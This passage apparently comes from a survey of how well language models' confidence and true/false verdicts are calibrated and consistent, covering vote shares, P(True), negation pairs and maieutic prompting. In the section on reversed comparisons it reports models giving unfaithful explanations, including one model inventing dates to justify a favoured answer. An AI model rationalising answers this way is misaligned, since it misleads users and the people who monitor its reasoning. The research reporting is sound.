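In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' direct probabilities were well calibrated on true/false questions when the prompt had a suitable format. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Letting a model see several of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them improved its judgements further.

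Those results mainly concern models without the later training on human feedback that chat models receive. Kadavath and colleagues found that models with this training looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. At a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. On two-answer questions, the adjustment keeps confidences in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not AUROC.

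Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on more than 15,000 four-option MMLU questions. They compared the probability each model gave its chosen option with and without explaining first. Every model was more confident on average after explaining, and its confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. The table gives the expected calibration error for five of the models. The last two columns cover only questions on which a model chose the same option both times.

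| Model | Direct | After explaining | Direct, same answer | After explaining, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

When a model gives the same answer both times, its accuracy cannot change, so the increase in the last column, which all seven models showed, must come from the probabilities. On the full set of questions, the two GPT models were better calibrated after explaining because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. Explaining can therefore improve a model's calibration on a whole test while making it more overconfident in the answers it would have given anyway.

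Confidence rises more on wrong answers partly because confidence in right answers starts higher and has less room to rise. For example, a probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. The average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers can also shrink without lowering AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

One of the paper's examples shows that confidence can rise without good reason. A model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its explanation, it called all four options symptoms, including bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. It then chose bradycardia, the right answer, with a probability about ten percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In another example, a coherent but mistaken explanation led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning.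 So the probability after explaining may still carry some information about whether the answer is correct, but within a narrow range near 1.

Explanations can mislead a separate model too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge whether answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 were correct, which is a two-answer task. On one set of questions, the published rates imply that about 36% of the answers were right, and that the judges accepted these shares of them:

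| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted after reading the explanation | Right answers accepted | Right answers accepted after reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 91% | 76% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

Showing Qwen3-8B the explanation made it accept nearly everything and lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 41.2%. Qwen3-32B accepted nearly everything even without the explanation. Asking a model for P(True) after showing it the explanation therefore risks measuring how persuasive the explanation is.

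### Confidence in words

The confidence a model states can differ from the probability it assigns to the verdict token. After explaining its reasoning, a model may assign the word "true" a probability close to 1 and still write "the claim is true, though I am only 70% sure".

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four base models. Every model reasoned about the question, then about its own confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Two test sets had open factual questions and four had multiple-choice questions, so no question had exactly two possible answers. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

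| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | TriviaQA | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4-32B, ordinary | NonambigQA | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1-32B, reasoning | NonambigQA | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |

In the GLM comparison, the reasoning model was less accurate but still had better confidence, so higher accuracy cannot account for the whole improvement. The count of 33 is less reliable, however, because the figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical in every column of the tables, and one set is probably a copy of the other.

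Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's explanations to find out which part mattered, then asked for the answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed between 72% and 73% for all the edited versions.

| Explanation | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
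| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No explanation | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When only the steps that supported the final answer remained, calibration was slightly worse than with no explanation. This largely reconciles the findings of Yoon and colleagues with those of Fu and colleagues, whose ordinary models wrote a few steps towards an answer. A one-sided explanation gives the model only reasons for its answer, while one that considers and rejects alternatives also records how hard they were to reject.

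Removing expressions of doubt worsened calibration but improved ranking. The model then used almost only two confidence levels, about 95% and 65%, which were too high on average but separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original levels did. A paper that reported only one of these measures could make the change look either helpful or harmful.

Ordinary models also improved when given three worked examples of this more exploratory style. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Simply making a reasoning model continue longer, by adding "Wait" to the end of its explanation, did not reliably help.

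Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models were overconfident. They asked four models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, to state their confidence on five test sets, one of which was the two-answer StrategyQA. The models typically stated more than 85%, even when they were wrong, and were poorly calibrated on StrategyQA. This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with ordinary models rather than with perfect calibration, because reasoning models can be overconfident but less so than ordinary ones. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models seldom stated less than 55%.

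Mei and colleagues then varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, which asks open questions, accuracy rose a little and calibration error rose more.

They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. With more reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This shows that more reasoning can reinforce a mistake, but the selection leaves out every question where more reasoning corrected a mistake. Users can't tell the two kinds of question apart, so they are exposed to both effects.

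Mei and colleagues gave each model's explanation to a fresh copy of that model and asked the copy to find flaws and state a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for R1 and o3-mini, most clearly on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, particularly on SimpleQA and StrategyQA. Averaged over the models, the strictest version of the prompt slightly worsened calibration on StrategyQA, so the method has not yet been shown to help on two-answer questions.

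### How well vote shares do in practice

The most favourable evidence for vote share comes from Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They drew 40 samples per question from 11 models on nine test sets. StrategyQA and a set of questions about whether sentences on sport are plausible have two possible answers, while four of the other sets are school arithmetic. These are the average Brier scores, for which lower is better:

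| Model | Vote share | Best form of stated confidence | Best form of P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.249 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.271 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 | not tested |

Vote share did better for all three models. However, it benefits when wrong answers can differ from one another, because they split the vote and so lower the vote share on questions the model often gets wrong. The averages therefore do not show that its advantage would be as large on two-answer questions, which have only one wrong answer.

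Large models also had better (lower) Brier scores when they explained before answering. But the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is 60% confident in every verdict scores 0.24, and one that is 90% confident in every verdict scores 0.09. Explanations that raised accuracy without improving calibration would therefore also lower the score.

Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples gave much more reliable confidence than one, and that gains usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Besides vote share, they tried the gap between the most common answer and the runner-up, and an entropy-based measure of how concentrated all the answers are. With two possible answers, both depend only on the vote share. If it is 80%, the gap is 60% and the entropy measure is 28%. All three rank verdicts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, but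 they cannot all be calibrated. The gap and the entropy measure are both 0 for an even split, although a coin toss between two verdicts is right half the time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the least favourable evidence, based on 265,000 samples drawn by 53 members of a graduate course. They sampled three sizes of GPT-4.1, 50 times per question, on competition mathematics and the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond. The rows below are for GPQA.

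| Model | Average vote share | Majority right | Calibration error | Wrong when vote share was at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, explaining first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

The largest model's samples agreed with each other the most, but its answers were no more accurate than those of the smaller models. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority was still wrong almost half the time. Explaining first improved mini's calibration almost entirely by raising its accuracy closer to its confidence. Its confidence, measured by average vote share, hardly changed.

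These results do not carry over directly to true/false judgements, and some of the apparent errors may not be real. Ding concedes that a few questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, and when the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error. The course members also wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions, GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed with each other more often than mini's did, although the two models were equally accurate.

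Ding also compared three measures of confidence on 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with being right was 0.31 for vote share, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were far wider than these differences. Combining all three gave a calibration error of 0.13, against 0.30 for vote share alone. However, the combination averages ranks, which always centre on about one half, and mini was right about half the time, so the low error may come more from this coincidence than from better information.

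### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Vote share cannot reveal a mistake that a model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on open-ended questions about science and trivia. They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 sampled ones and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. As models grew, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

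They then measured how well different signals separated right answers from each kind of error. Of these signals, semantic entropy is the most similar to vote share. It groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. The table gives AUROC on the science questions.

| Model | Signal | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
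| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.825 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | P(True) | 0.759 | 0.616 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors already have the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with them, and ties count as one half. The result for P(True) is more informative because, although it also got worse, it stayed above chance. This means a model's judgement of its own answer can contain information that repeated sampling misses. Vote share may therefore be the better source of confidence when errors vary across samples, and P(True) when the model repeats the same error.

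Small classifiers trained to detect errors from the model's activations worked best. For Llama 3.1 8B, one scored 0.792 on self-consistent errors in the science questions, and 0.866 when Tan and colleagues added the activations of a second model that had read the same answer. A second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

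Ding's figures for overlap are much higher. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong. The two findings are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. With four options, two wrong answers often match by chance. On true/false claims, Ding's measure would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

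Thinking seems to make vote share slightly worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Althoubi compared Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, using eight samples per question. On the mathematics set used to develop the method, the AUROC of vote share was 0.952 without thinking and 0.918 with it. On four other sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, it was 0.869 without and 0.805 with. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that wrong answers agree with each other more often when thinking is on.

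Ranking carried over between models better than calibration did. Althoubi combined six signals into a score, fitted it on one family of models and applied it to others. Its AUROC stayed above 0.8 in five of six cases. But a score fitted on Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo 3 itself. A table that converts vote shares into probabilities therefore needs rechecking whenever the model changes, even if verdicts with high vote shares still tend to be right.

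Two-answer questions also limit how good any ranking can be, because lucky guesses are so common. Althoubi derives a ceiling for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. No signal from the model can separate its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so those pairs count as one half. For two possible answers and an accuracy of a, the formula simplifies to

highest possible AUROC = (3a − 1) / (2a)

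| Accuracy | Ceiling with two answers | Ceiling with four answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

An AUROC of 0.80 would thus be close to the maximum for a model that is right on 75% of true/false claims, but well below the maximum on four-option questions. Real models have also learned some things wrongly or only partly, so these maximums are only a guide.

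## Whether verdicts stay consistent on a claim and its opposite

Repeated sampling cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, but asking about the opposite claim sometimes can. If the model gives the same verdict on a claim and its negation, one of the verdicts must be wrong, and a user can see this without knowing the right answer. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, mentions that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

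### What a paired score adds

Pairwise accuracy counts a pair only if both verdicts are right, so a model that answers "true" to everything scores 50% on single claims and 0% on pairs. The two scores together also show what kind of mistakes a model makes. If a is accuracy on single claims and b is pairwise accuracy, then

share of pairs given the same verdict twice = 2(a − b)

share of pairs with both verdicts wrong = 1 − 2a + b

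The table applies these formulas to the Com2Sense test scores published by Singh and colleagues and by Jung and colleagues. UnifiedQA-3B is a model trained on the task, and maieutic prompting, explained below, is Jung and colleagues' own method.

| Judge | Single claims right | Both right | Same verdict twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
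| BERT-base | 51.8% | 12.9% | 77.8% | 9.3% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3% | 51.3% | 40.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-3, maieutic prompting | 75.0% | 68.7% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

UnifiedQA-3B and GPT-3 are less than four points apart on single claims but 17 points apart on pairs.

Com2Sense pairs are not strict negations. A model that prefers a mop to a broom for both spilled milk and spilled cereal is wrong about the cereal, but it does not contradict itself. A model that gives both statements in a pair the same verdict has therefore missed the detail that changes the answer, which is a milder fault than the albatross contradiction.

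### Three faults in GPT-3's explanations

Jung and colleagues inspected 100 GPT-3 answers to questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0 and found three faults in a considerable number of cases. Welleck, one of the researchers, gives an example of each in the talk *Maeutic Prompting* (2022).

Some explanations did not support the verdict. Asked to judge "Smoke is not the source of fire", GPT-3 wrote that smoke is a result of fire and concluded that the claim was false. The explanation is correct, but it implies that the claim is true.

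GPT-3 also gave the same verdict to a claim and its opposite. It said it was true that one comes after zero and also that one comes before zero.

In other cases, GPT-3 judged its own explanation false. It judged the claim that butterflies fly with three wings false, with the explanation that they have four. It also judged the claim that butterflies have four wings false, with the explanation that they have two on each side. Two on each side makes four, so this explanation contradicts the verdict, as in the smoke example.

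A majority vote does not directly correct these faults, because it counts only the verdicts, not the text before them, so the smoke explanation would count as a vote for "false".

### Scores on CREAK's contrast set

Onoe and colleagues built CREAK's contrast set by writing a true and a false version of each of 100 claims, changing as few words as possible. Jung and colleagues discuss scores on this set alongside pairwise accuracy, but the scores measure accuracy on single claims. Onoe and colleagues report that always giving the same verdict scores 50.0%, whereas it would score 0% if both verdicts in a pair had to be right.

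Single-claim accuracy limits pairwise accuracy without fixing it. Pairwise accuracy can be no higher than a and no lower than 2a − 1.

| Method (GPT-3) | Contrast-set accuracy | Possible pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55.2% | 10.4–55.2% |
| One explanation | 59.4% | 18.8–59.4% |
| Vote over 20 explanations | 64.8% | 29.6–64.8% |
| Maieutic prompting | 77.4% | 54.8–77.4% |

The ranges overlap, so these scores do not show that explaining or voting made GPT-3 more consistent. Jung and colleagues report actual pairwise accuracy only on Com2Sense, and only for maieutic prompting and models trained on the task.

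*Don't Let It Hallucinate* lists a larger, 500-claim version of the set, and the scores also seem to come from that version. With 200 claims, every score would be a multiple of half a point, and 55.2% is not. With 500 claims, the standard error of a difference is about 3 points, ignoring the fact that both methods judged the same claims. The gains from explaining (4.2 points) and from voting (5.4 points) are each less than two standard errors, so either could be chance, but the combined gain of 9.6 points is unlikely to be.

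Jung and colleagues say that their method, maieutic prompting, leads the alternatives by substantially more on paired tests. This is true against models trained on the task, but not against other ways of prompting GPT-3. Its lead over majority voting, for example, fell from 14.7 points on ordinary CREAK claims to 12.6 on the paired contrast set.

### How maieutic prompting works

The name refers to Socrates' way of questioning people until their beliefs come into conflict. The method has five steps:

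1. GPT-3 reads the claim followed by "True, because" and completes the sentence three times. It does the same with "False, because", so it argues for both verdicts.
2. GPT-3 judges each explanation as a claim in its own right, then judges its negation. A program can form the negation by adding a phrase such as "It is wrong to say that". If the two verdicts are opposite, the explanation passes.
3. If they are the same, GPT-3 writes one reason why the explanation might be true and one why it might be false, and the program tests those in the same way. It then stops and discards every branch that does not end in a statement that passed.
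4. The program turns the remaining statements, and the logical links between them, into constraints with weights.
5. A solver marks the claim and each statement true or false so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight. Computer scientists call this problem weighted MAX-SAT.

GPT-3 argued that the claim "War cannot have a tie" is true because wars always have a victor and a loser. It then judged both this explanation and its negation to be true, so the explanation failed the consistency test. At the next level of explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the loser is not always clear, and this statement passed.

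In the basic version, both kinds of weight come from GPT-3's own probabilities. The weight of a statement E measures how strongly the model believes it:

belief = P(true | E) / [ P(true | E) + P(true | not E) ]

The weight of the link between E and the verdict it argues for measures how much more readily the model writes E for that verdict than for the opposite one:

link = P(E | claim, verdict) / [ P(E | claim, verdict) + P(E | claim, opposite verdict) ]

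Jung and colleagues illustrate the constraints with the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, and the explanation "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". Suppose the model also wrote "True, because Captain Kirk commands a starship". This second explanation and the four weights below are invented.

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kirk is a character in Star Trek | 0.90 |
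| If Kirk is a character in Star Trek, the claim is false | 0.80 |
| Kirk commands a starship | 0.95 |
| If Kirk commands a starship, the claim is true | 0.55 |

The four constraints cannot all hold, because the upper two make the claim false and the lower two make it true. Their weights add up to 3.20. If the claim is false, the solver has to break one of the lower two, and breaking the lowest-weight link, at 0.55, leaves 2.65. If the claim is true, the solver has to break one of the upper two and can keep at most 2.40. Since 2.65 is higher, the verdict is that the claim is false.

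The two explanations would have tied in a majority vote. The solver breaks the tie by dropping only the weak link from commanding a starship to being in Star Wars, so it keeps both statements.

### How much depends on the entailment model

In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues used a separate, much smaller entailment model for the links instead of GPT-3's probabilities. This model classifies one sentence as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. It compared every pair of statements in the tree, and each implication or contradiction it found became a constraint with weight 1. In the Captain Kirk example, it would probably find that being a Star Trek character contradicts the claim and that commanding a starship neither implies nor contradicts it.

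They then removed or changed parts of the method and measured accuracy on single claims from the Com2Sense development set:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% |
| GPT-3's probabilities in place of the entailment model | 65.6% |
| Explanations written without a given verdict | 68.4% |
| Greedy decoding for all explanations | 67.2% |
| One level of explanations instead of two | 61.3% |

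A majority vote scored 61.4% on the same claims, so the full method gained 11.1 points over voting. Without the entailment model the gain is 4.2 points, so more than 60% of the full method's gain depends on that model. The basic version can run without supervision, as Jung and colleagues say, but the entailment model was trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled.

Questioning the explanations matters at least as much. With only one level, the method did no better than a majority vote, even though GPT-3 still generated explanations for both verdicts. Adding a third level did not improve the results, and neither did generating more than three explanations per verdict.

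The benefit was smaller on StrategyQA, where maieutic prompting scored 60.7%, one explanation 58.2% and a direct answer 56.3%.

Whether an explanation passes the test in step 2 may also depend on how the program words the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly between negation with a prefix, such as "un-", and negation with "not", even though the meaning was the same.

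### Reversed comparisons

Models can give a plausible explanation for each of two contradictory verdicts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". The models answered each question ten times, explaining before each answer. The questions compared little-known places, books, films and people, so they were harder than most comparisons people ask about.

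The researchers classed a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points on questions of that type, and it was less accurate on the question whose right answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
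| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

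One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" 126 times out of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" means little between continents.

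A majority vote would make this contradiction more common. Two single answers, one to each question, contradict each other about 63% of the time. Two majority verdicts, each over 41 answers, would contradict each other about 95% of the time, because "no" is the more common answer to both questions. Voting removes a contradiction only if the model's more common answers to the two questions are opposite, and those answers can both be right or both be wrong.

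Arcuschin and colleagues favour the view that the models leaned towards an answer and then justified it, but say they have not established the cause. Different wordings might instead lead a model to recall different facts. In the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, only the stated facts changed in about half of those pairs, which fits either explanation. In about 18%, the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, which differences in recall cannot explain.

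One case in which a model changed its facts between questions also suggests a lean towards "yes". Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and then the reverse. It answered "yes" to the first question 25 times out of 25 and to the second 23 times out of 25, inventing different dates for *Puratchikkaaran* to fit. Without thinking, it replied that it did not know the date. If it had invented dates without favouring either answer, so many "yes" answers to both questions would have been very unlikely.

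The lowest rates in the table are uncertain. After filtering, one of the researchers still judged about 2% of the pairs ambiguous, and nine of the sixteen rates are below 2%. When the team drew 100 answers per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, only about three quarters of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

Every model explained first, so the study does not show whether direct answers are more or less consistent. It suggests that longer reasoning improves consistency, since R1 had a lower rate of inconsistent verdicts than V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell when it could think. Part of Claude's improvement came from not giving a clear verdict. With 1,024 thinking tokens, it gave no clear verdict at least once on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000.

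A follow-up, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found more varied cases of unfaithful explanations in a reasoning model, again without planted hints. It describes selected examples and doesn't report how often such cases occur. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite a 2026 training method by Hase and Potts that uses inverted questions. With this method, a monitor could much more easily tell from a model's explanations what had influenced it.

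### Negation in newer models

*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Recent models handle a simple negation well when the answer is yes or no. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions with four rewordings of each. The models could also answer "cannot be determined", so the questions had more than two possible answers.

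GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions of a question correctly only 60.3% of the time. Simple negation caused few of these failures. The model was consistent on a question and its negation 94.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was consistent 98.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini did worse on double negatives (84.6%) and on contrapositives (72.4%), which turn "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

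Gu and Chen describe these consistency figures as the share of cases with both answers right. That cannot be correct, because Claude Sonnet 4's figure for negation is 96.9%, which is higher than its 95.1% accuracy on the original questions alone. The figures seem to count pairs of answers that are logically consistent, whether or not the answers are right.

Telling the models to think step by step hardly changed how often they got all five versions of a question right. The share rose by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and did not rise for GPT-5.4. But the original prompt did not forbid the models from reasoning before the final answer, so the comparison may understate what explaining adds.

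High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. Without that category, high effort raised its score from 85.7% to 97.7%. Forcing a choice between true and false would prevent this error, though some of the forced answers might still be wrong.

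Negation remains much harder in open questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after they had answered the ordinary version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The open models they tested repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The questions are odd enough that a model may read "not" as a mistake, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would accept both a claim and its negation.

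### Consistent and wrong

A model can be perfectly consistent without using any information about whether the claims are true. A program that called every claim containing "not" false and every other claim true would give opposite verdicts on every claim and its negation. If half of the original claims were true, it would judge both claims correctly in half of the pairs and neither in the rest. A trained model could learn part of this rule from its data, since Onoe and colleagues found that "not" was more common in CREAK's false claims than in its true ones.

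A model can also be consistent about something false it has learned. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will accept that claim and reject the negation. Arcuschin and colleagues' conditions would not catch this case, because they require accuracy to differ between the two questions and here it is 0% on both.

The Com2Sense scores show how often consistent verdicts can be wrong. GPT-3 with maieutic prompting gave opposite verdicts on 87.4% of pairs and was right on 79% of those. UnifiedQA-3B gave opposite verdicts on only 59.9% of pairs, but was right on 86% of those. Maieutic prompting selects verdicts that are consistent with each other, and some sets of false statements are also highly consistent. Six experts rated the statements that the method had marked true on 50 wrongly answered questions and found only 42% fully factual.

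Identical verdicts on a claim and its opposite are still a useful warning of error. If UnifiedQA-3B withheld its verdict whenever it judged both claims in a pair the same way, its accuracy on the rest would rise from 71% to 86%, but it would give no verdict on 40% of pairs. The same rule would raise the accuracy of GPT-3 with maieutic prompting only from 75% to 79%, because the method has already removed most of the inconsistencies that would have revealed its errors.
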